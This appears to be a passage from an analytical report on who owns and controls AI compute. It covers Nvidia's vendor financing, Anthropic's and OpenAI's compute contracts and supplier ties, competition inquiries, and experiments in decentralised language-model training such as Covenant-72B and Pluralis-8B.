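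High margins make this kind of support cheap for Nvidia. Chips that sell for $1 billion cost it about $250 million to make. If Nvidia lent a customer the full price and was never repaid, it would lose the $250 million it spent making the chips, while a bank that made the same loan would lose the full $1 billion. This advantage disappears in a shortage, because another customer would have paid cash for those chips. Vendor financing therefore costs Nvidia least in a glut, which is also when a neocloud is most likely to fail.

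Critics call such arrangements circular financing and suspect that they inflate demand. Cen and colleagues describe loops in which company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A. They regard these loops as a possible sign of concentration or anti-competitive behaviour, although some are ordinary features of a healthy industry. Nvidia used its August 2026 results to answer the critics, Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. Kress argued that growth was spreading beyond the hyperscalers and that other buyers would make up roughly half of the data-centre business, according to Fortune (2026).

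That reply is weaker than it looks, since those other buyers include the neoclouds that Nvidia supports. But Nvidia doesn't seem to be mostly buying from itself. Its $32 billion in neocloud commitments is less than the group spent on its products in the quarter to October, and leases usually run for years. The total could still understate Nvidia's influence if each lease helps a neocloud borrow several times the lease's value.

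In November, Kress said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting operators and expected them to bring their own capital and buildings with power. Tunguz thinks this will slow the smaller neoclouds and strengthen the hyperscalers. If so, some of the dispersal of compute among owners depends on the balance sheet of Nvidia, which dominates chip-making.

### The customers' leverage over Nvidia

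In the October quarter, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Revenue from the second group rose 195 percent from a year earlier, while total data-centre revenue rose 110 percent. These figures imply that the second group's share grew from about 31 to 44 percent over the year.

| Quarter | Hyperscale customers | Other data-centre customers | Others' share |
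|---|---:|---:|---:|
| August to October 2025 (derived) | $35 billion | $16 billion | 31% |
| May to July 2026 | $49 billion | $40 billion | 45% |
| August to October 2026 | $60 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

This is the clearest sign in Nvidia's accounts that demand has spread to more buyers, though the shift paused in the latest quarter. It doesn't directly show that ownership of compute has spread, because the table omits TPUs and Amazon's chips, and the group of other buyers includes some very large companies. Nvidia also seems to define hyperscale customers more broadly than Epoch AI does, since the derived share for late 2025 is 69 percent, well above the roughly 55 percent that Epoch AI assigns to the five largest data-centre owners for that year.

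A handful of customers bring in more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which gives them strong bargaining power. If they moved a tenth of their purchases to their own chips, Nvidia would lose about $6 billion a quarter. They can credibly threaten to do so even if their chips are worse. Nvidia charges about four times its production cost, so a hyperscaler that pays 1.6 times the production cost for its own design saves money as long as its chip does more than 40 percent as much work per dollar of manufacturing as Nvidia's. Engineering costs raise that threshold, but spread over a million chips they add little to the cost of each.

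So far the threat has had little visible effect on prices, since Nvidia's margin was higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. One reason is that hyperscalers also rent out chips, and many of their customers want Nvidia's. Even Anthropic, which has ordered TPUs worth billions, is getting more Nvidia capacity through cloud companies. Smaller customers can't make a comparable threat. Like buyers of Bitmain's mining machines, they benefit from competition only if another maker offers them a product that is nearly as good.

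### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities on three continents have looked into Nvidia. In 2024, the American press reported that Justice Department officials were asking whether the company penalised customers who also bought rivals' chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. The reports are evidence that officials suspected this practice, but they don't establish that Nvidia engaged in it.

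In June 2024, France's competition authority published an opinion on generative AI that raised concerns about developers' dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The opinion covered the whole sector and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs.

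China's market regulator went further in September 2025, when it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law and the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The short statement did not explain the violation and came during trade talks with the United States, so it is hard to judge as evidence about competition. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

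Akimitsu doubts that competition law can do much about the most concentrated steps in the supply chain, because they are abroad or controlled by states. American authorities can bring a case against Nvidia, but TSMC and ASML are largely beyond their reach. A successful case against Nvidia might make it easier for customers to switch to other chips, but the makers of those chips would still need memory from the same three companies and, in most cases, packaging from TSMC.

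## OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies that rent them compute

OpenAI and Anthropic create much of the demand for AI chips but buy few of them. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from cloud companies that buy its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words.

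Who has more power in such a relationship depends on the contract and on each side's alternatives.

### How much compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI was formerly xAI.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---:|---:|---|
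| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |
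| Total | 6.13 million | | |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported of the three largest. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. The ranges for the Google and Meta laboratories are wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips the parent companies own but not how they divide them.

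Many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were still waiting to be installed. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it took two quarters, 12 million were running, and the five used 51 percent. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. CoreWeave's installation times fell from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, which supports the shorter delay. However, Nvidia sometimes books a sale before a cloud company receives the machines, which can lengthen the time between sale and use.

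Use looks less concentrated than ownership. The five largest owners had 71 percent of the stock, and Google alone had a quarter, whereas OpenAI used about 11 percent of the running chips. Part of the difference comes from counting laboratories instead of whole companies. Google kept roughly 2 million running H100 equivalents outside its cloud business, more than OpenAI rented, and used some of them to recommend videos and choose advertisements. The compute that the five laboratories didn't use went to similar systems, smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

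### Two developers and the rest of the world

OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15 and 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The projection in which two developers go from 20 to about 80 percent within five years assumes that they quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock triples. After t years their share is

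share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which comes to 27 percent after one year, 47 percent after three and 84 percent after five. Starting at 15 percent would give 63 percent after five years.

The growth rates matter more than the starting point, and nobody can be confident they will last. If the world's AI compute tripled every year for five years while the two developers' compute quadrupled, the world would have 243 times as much and the developers about a thousand times as much. Once the developers used most of the world's AI compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry could build more. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

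Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If it spends the same in the fourth quarter, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion, up from a reported $6.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. On these rough figures, the two companies' combined spending would rise from $23 billion in 2025 to $79 billion in 2026, a 3.4-fold increase.

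The world's stock seems to be growing more slowly than the projection assumes. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued, sales during 2026 would add some 29 million H100e to the 20 million already sold, and the stock would grow about 2.5-fold. If the two developers paid the same price for a unit of compute in both years, their compute grew 36 percent faster than the world's, close to the one-third in the projection.

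| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after two years | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4-fold (Epoch AI's case) | 3-fold | 36% | 4.8 |
| 3.4-fold (from 2026 spending) | 2.5-fold | 37% | 4.5 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 51% | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 29% | 7.6 |

The price assumption could be wrong in either direction. Newer chips deliver more compute per dollar, which would widen the developers' lead in growth. But GPU rents rose 30 percent early in the year, and Anthropic may have paid well above the usual rate for Colossus 1. OpenAI's $50 billion is also a planned figure, which the company may not reach.

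Whether the growth continues depends on customers. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic then grew more slowly in the third quarter. It had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $5 billion on short-term compute. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

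The companies that own the hardware decide how much compute there is to rent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, about nine times what OpenAI and Anthropic together would pay for compute.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document a company must give American regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing and its November amendments describe the company's supply contracts in unusual detail. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the original terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimum payments, including an increase of almost $7 billion for Google.

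| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a similar breach, except for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
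| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after an initial period |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimum payments even if it leaves the machines idle. Spread evenly from November 2026 to the end dates, the minimums come to about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on all its compute. The payments fall due only as the suppliers hand over capacity, so a cloud company that finishes building late has to wait longer for its money.

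Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations are far larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The obligations up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash and investments at $131 billion, enough for nearly two years of payments at the first year's rate. After that, Anthropic needs much more revenue or new money from investors.

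Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers can leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand falls, Anthropic therefore takes the first loss, and the cloud companies lose money only if Anthropic can't pay them.

### The SpaceXAI contracts

SpaceXAI supplies Anthropic with Nvidia chips under two agreements that are much easier to end. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on. Either company can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other. If either gave notice on both at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay roughly $12 billion to $19 billion from December onwards, a small part of the $120.5 billion maximum.

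The right to leave is as much a risk to Anthropic as a benefit. SpaceXAI, whose Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude, could take back its compute with three months' notice. At full delivery, Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly what it spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. If chips were scarce, Anthropic would struggle to replace that much compute in three months.

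In May 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote of its deal to rent compute to Anthropic that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms each company has filed. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month, and either company could have left by early November. Under the October terms, neither can leave before April 2027. Anthropic got more compute and a few more months of certainty, and SpaceX kept the option of raising the price or using the chips itself.

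Using that option would cost SpaceX a lot of money, however. Anthropic is its largest customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Cape Fear Advisors, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company. SpaceX's threat to leave is most credible when another customer is waiting for the compute, so the chip surplus that appeared in late November weakened its bargaining position. A new shortage would strengthen it.

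### Suppliers that are also investors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. The agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99 percent and Amazon's at 12 percent. But each investor can waive its cap, so Anthropic can't rely on the caps to keep a supplier's stake small.

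Anthropic's voting rules give it better protection. Its strategic partners hold shares with almost no votes, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After the public offering, a company that belongs to the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Google and Amazon therefore can't vote the management out.

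Amazon and Google influence Anthropic through the conditions they attach to further funding. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon. This gives Anthropic a reason to expand on Amazon's cloud even when another supplier is slightly cheaper. Google has offered up to $20 billion until December 2030, although the amount falls by as much as $10 billion if Google buys shares in the public offering. Some of the conditions concern Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies, and others set revenue targets. Anthropic has met such targets before, but if revenue falls short, Google can defer the money when Anthropic would find its minimum payments hardest to meet.

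Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans that it couldn't convert into shares without exceeding its cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon may choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic.

Owning shares also gives the suppliers a reason to treat Anthropic well. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. If Amazon imposed terms harsh enough to lower Anthropic's value, it could lose more on those shares than it gained from renting out compute.

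### Borrowing on a supplier's credit

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on the big cloud providers. Its S-1 includes plans for its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But much of the borrowing for hardware outside those clouds relies on the credit of Anthropic's suppliers.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the machines and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, Google's TPU partner, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

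Lenders charge 5.75 percent on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on the part it doesn't. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. That figure overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the holders of the cheaper debt also get repaid first. Still, investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which suggests that Anthropic could borrow on its own at a higher interest rate.

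Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent for Anthropic's use. Google backs part of Fluidstack's rent. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which began as Bitcoin miners, sponsor three of the sites, so some power connections built for mining now serve Anthropic.

These arrangements spread ownership among lenders, developers and project companies, but a default would give suppliers more control. Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease on the TPUs or have the machines sold. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Google could take over Fluidstack's lease on the building if Fluidstack stopped paying.

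### How far a developer can shop around

Anthropic's strongest bargaining tool is its ability to run models on several kinds of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025, and Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs made up the rest. If a supplier asks too much for new capacity, Anthropic can place its next order elsewhere. It can't do this with existing orders, because it would still owe the minimum payments. Having several suppliers therefore helps a developer more when its demand is growing than when it is falling.

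Amazon has reason to fear losing Anthropic as a customer. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic used around 58 percent of Amazon's installed Trainium2 capacity. No other outside customer uses nearly as much, and Amazon might struggle to find another tenant for chips that few developers have written software for. Anthropic also relies on cloud providers to sell its models. Sales through their platforms brought in perhaps 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from running models in 2025, and it paid the providers $360 million as their share.

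Anthropic also has some room to absorb the loss of a supplier. According to Downing, less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. It could keep its revenue coming in by using some research machines to serve customers, though it would then fall behind on its next models.

OpenAI uses fewer kinds of chip, mostly Nvidia's, but it has also added suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors. OpenAI had already brought in Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has since signed with Amazon. Parekh puts its compute deals at about $750 billion by September 2026.

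Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them. Running them may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet, and OpenAI probably can't redirect any of that compute to research. OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue from these sales until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and has received none since.

### What competition authorities found

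In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue, access to confidential technical and business information, and rights to be consulted on or to limit some of the developers' decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder to switch clouds and could leave other companies short of compute and engineers. The report did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had created one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and encouraged investment across the industry.

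Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnerships counted as mergers. It decided in September 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British business was too small, and in November that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. The CMA added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Anthropic said its investors did not limit its independence or its freedom to work with others, and Google pointed out that Anthropic used several clouds.

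Merger rules are poorly suited to these contracts. Regulators applying them ask whether one company can steer another's decisions, and Anthropic's suppliers have almost no votes. Minimum payments that run until 2036, and funding that arrives only as Anthropic expands its use of Amazon's cloud, can limit a developer's choices without giving anyone legal control. The FTC staff's questions about switching and spending were more relevant to the terms in the S-1, but they led to no ruling.

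In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a monopoly case against Google over internet search, asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. A year later Google agreed to invest another $10 billion in Anthropic.

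## Training language models over the internet

A developer that can't afford to own or rent a data centre may be able to use hardware that other people already own. In decentralised training, separately owned machines train one model together over the ordinary internet. This approach tests whether idle devices can serve as a shared reserve of compute for AI.

Several small companies have trained working language models over the internet. Their largest runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The article concludes that developers can overcome slow connections but probably won't gather enough compute to catch up this decade.

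### Why training needs fast connections

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, its internal numbers, a little at a time. The model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually split the work by giving each machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. For each batch of data, the machines calculate how the parameters should change, then average those changes to keep their copies identical. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, so each exchange is quick.

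A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that at this speed, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years for communication alone. Each exchange would send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter, or about 43 trillion bits in total, which would take eight days. Training used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, so it required about 235,000 exchanges.

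### Sending less data

The simplest remedy is for machines to exchange data less often. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change. In their experiments, training for up to 500 steps between exchanges caused only a small loss of quality. Exchanging every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten.

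Machines can also compress each update. Rounding 32-bit numbers to 4 bits reduces the traffic by another factor of eight, which brings the time in the example down to a little over a year. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a more drastic method that their company, Covenant AI, used to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Their machines divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction of more than 146 times. The machines kept a running record of what they had left out and added it to later updates, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually be sent.

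Both methods still require every participant to hold the whole model, which at 72 billion parameters takes a server full of data-centre chips. Pluralis Research, another start-up, instead divided the layers of its model Pluralis-8B into seven stages and gave each machine one. Text passes through the stages in order, so the machines have to send one another their intermediate results.

Those results are large too. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate that a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 million bits at every boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. They designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct the full 5,120 exactly, which cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds. Machines that hold the same stage also have to stay synchronized, so they average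 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps while training continues.

Splitting a model across machines gets easier as the model grows. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses each boundary between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so each machine computes more for every bit it sends. However, a larger model may also need more stages, and every stage adds another trip across the internet.

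### The cost in extra computation

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and the problem gets worse as more machines take part. Epoch AI infers from published experiments that going from one node (a participating computer or cluster) to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes has the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single site to train an equally good model. Such a network with half the raw speed of a data centre would do about a twelfth as much useful work.

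This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, and Epoch AI calls it naive. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, ran a smaller test in 2024 with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. Four nodes that exchanged updates every 125 steps needed 20 percent more compute to match a single cluster, according to an online discussion of the company's work, *INTELLECT-1 Release*.

### From volunteers to the INTELLECT models

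Early projects relied on volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which people with consumer hardware finished a training run in 22 days. The same run would have taken a server with eight older Nvidia chips more than three months.

In late 2024 Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 nodes took part, each with eight Nvidia H100s, and the company approved the participants in advance. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for seven or eight minutes.

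Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing model with 32 billion parameters through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and is trained to produce more like the ones that score best. Writing answers suits scattered machines because they need to communicate little and can keep working for a few training steps with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 nodes contributed. Writing the answers used four times as much compute as the training itself.

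Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 at a central site. In July 2026 it raised $130 million from investors including Nvidia (Silicon Valley Daily, *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect*, 2026). It now sells computing and training services to more than 6,000 customers.

### Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to pass through the model and another four to work out the corrections. For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. For Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, it gives about 2.6 × 10²². Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²², a reasonable difference because the formula leaves out some of the work.

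| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Estimated compute | 4.8 × 10²³ operations | 2.6 × 10²² operations |
| What each participant held | The whole model | One of seven stages |
| Minimum hardware | Eight Nvidia B200s | One approved graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
| Outside participants at once | 17 on average, at most 20 | About 60 |
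| Outside participants in total | At least 70 | 330 machines from 176 operators |

Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but few people have eight B200s. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's report on a competing system, estimates that renting them costs about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. Covenant AI also let at most 20 participants contribute to each update.

Pluralis had much lower requirements. Besides the graphics card, a machine needed 80 gigabytes of main memory, a 200-megabit download speed and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Of the 330 machines, 55 percent used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the rest used data-centre or workstation cards. Gaming cards' share of the active machines fell during the run, from about 49 percent in late May to about 40 percent in late June. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than an ordinary gaming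 computer, so many of the gaming cards were probably in servers rather than in people's homes.

Pluralis received requests to join its training run from 612 internet addresses and accepted 208 of them. It rejected almost nine in ten of the others because the run was full. More machines would have lengthened the averaging rounds and increased the risk that copies of the model drifted apart.

Outside participants in both runs used only Nvidia chips, so neither run reduced dependence on the dominant chipmaker, although Pluralis showed that people can contribute with Nvidia's gaming cards.

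### Who ran the networks

A network that accepts strangers has to deal with faulty and dishonest work. Cruz recounts that when Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion-100B, opened an earlier version of its system to the public in June 2025, the system collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. Covenant AI and Pluralis each gave a central party the job of keeping out faulty and dishonest work.

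The Covenant-72B training run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants with tokens. Covenant AI later came into dispute with Bittensor. A validator took a sample of the participants' updates and checked whether each one improved the model. It also checked whether the update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which a copied update would not do. The validator then chose which updates to include. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by the American internet company Cloudflare.

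Dozens of owners supplied the chips for the run on Templar, Covenant AI's training network, but the validator with the largest stake of tokens decided whose work counted. That validator usually also kept the saved copies of the model that newcomers loaded, according to *checkpoint one*, an update Templar published during the run. When the validator became unstable, participants could fall out of sync.

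Pluralis had even more control. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized". Pluralis operated a server that admitted machines, assigned each to a stage and could shut one out by not renewing its credentials. Only Pluralis machines held the first and last stages, and only they calculated the averages.

Pluralis probably supplied most of the computing power as well. It ran 44 machines throughout the public phase, and the 24 in the first and last stages accounted for 30 percent of the pool's peak speed. If the other 20 were of the same type, Pluralis provided about 56 percent. The whole pool, including these machines, had roughly the peak speed of 40 H100s.

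The two companies also treated the finished parameters differently. Covenant AI published its model for anyone to download. Pluralis wants contributors to share in the income from a model, which is difficult if anyone can copy it, so it is working on ways to make the parameters impossible to extract. Each outside machine that trained Pluralis-8B held only one stage, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and kept the saved copies, so it could have assembled the whole model.

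### Comparison with centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2, and with two earlier models trained over the internet. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande test everyday reasoning. The compute figures use the same formula as before.

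| Model | Where it trained | Compute | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% | 75.9% |
| K2 | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% | 80.4% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% | 57.0% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

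Covenant-72B is roughly level with K2 and somewhat behind LLaMA-2-70B on everyday reasoning, though it used little more than half of LLaMA-2-70B's compute. It is far better than the earlier internet-trained models, one of which, Consilience, scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a four-choice test.

These scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models learned from different data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at choosing training data. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B beat the chat version of K2 at following instructions but scored lower on school mathematics problems, 64 percent to K2's 79.

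For a more controlled comparison, Pluralis trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same data and compression as Pluralis-8B. The reference model predicted the next token slightly better, but its training ran for only 27,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for Pluralis-8B. Because both models used the same compression, the comparison doesn't measure how much compression reduced quality. In a separate test with a model of about 1 billion parameters, compressing the data passed between stages caused no visible loss of quality.

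Both companies kept their machines reasonably busy. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they computed almost 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1. For the same peak computing speed, Pluralis processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. Chips in the stages open to outsiders were busy less than half the time on average, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case people left.

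### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, xAI's leading model. But they had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap after t years would be

gap = 1,000 × (5/20)ᵗ

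and would close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

Epoch AI doubts that the faster rate will last, because someone has to supply the hardware. It uses two large networks as guides. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. In 100 days, a network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model like GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining machines and sites are worth about $30 billion. Spent on AI, that amount would pay for a data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

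Even a training network as large as Bitcoin would soon fall behind frontier training runs. If those runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's level of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would exceed the network's 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in little more than a year. Commercial operators might also take over the network if it paid participants as well as Bitcoin does, as they took over Bitcoin mining.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. It expects this to allow three to six more years of rapid growth. If runs grew 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

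The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The batch sizes and timings in Lidin and colleagues' paper imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶, or about 4,000 times slower. The lower figure fits better with Epoch AI's range for future growth, since Folding@home's peak speed was less than three times the higher figure.

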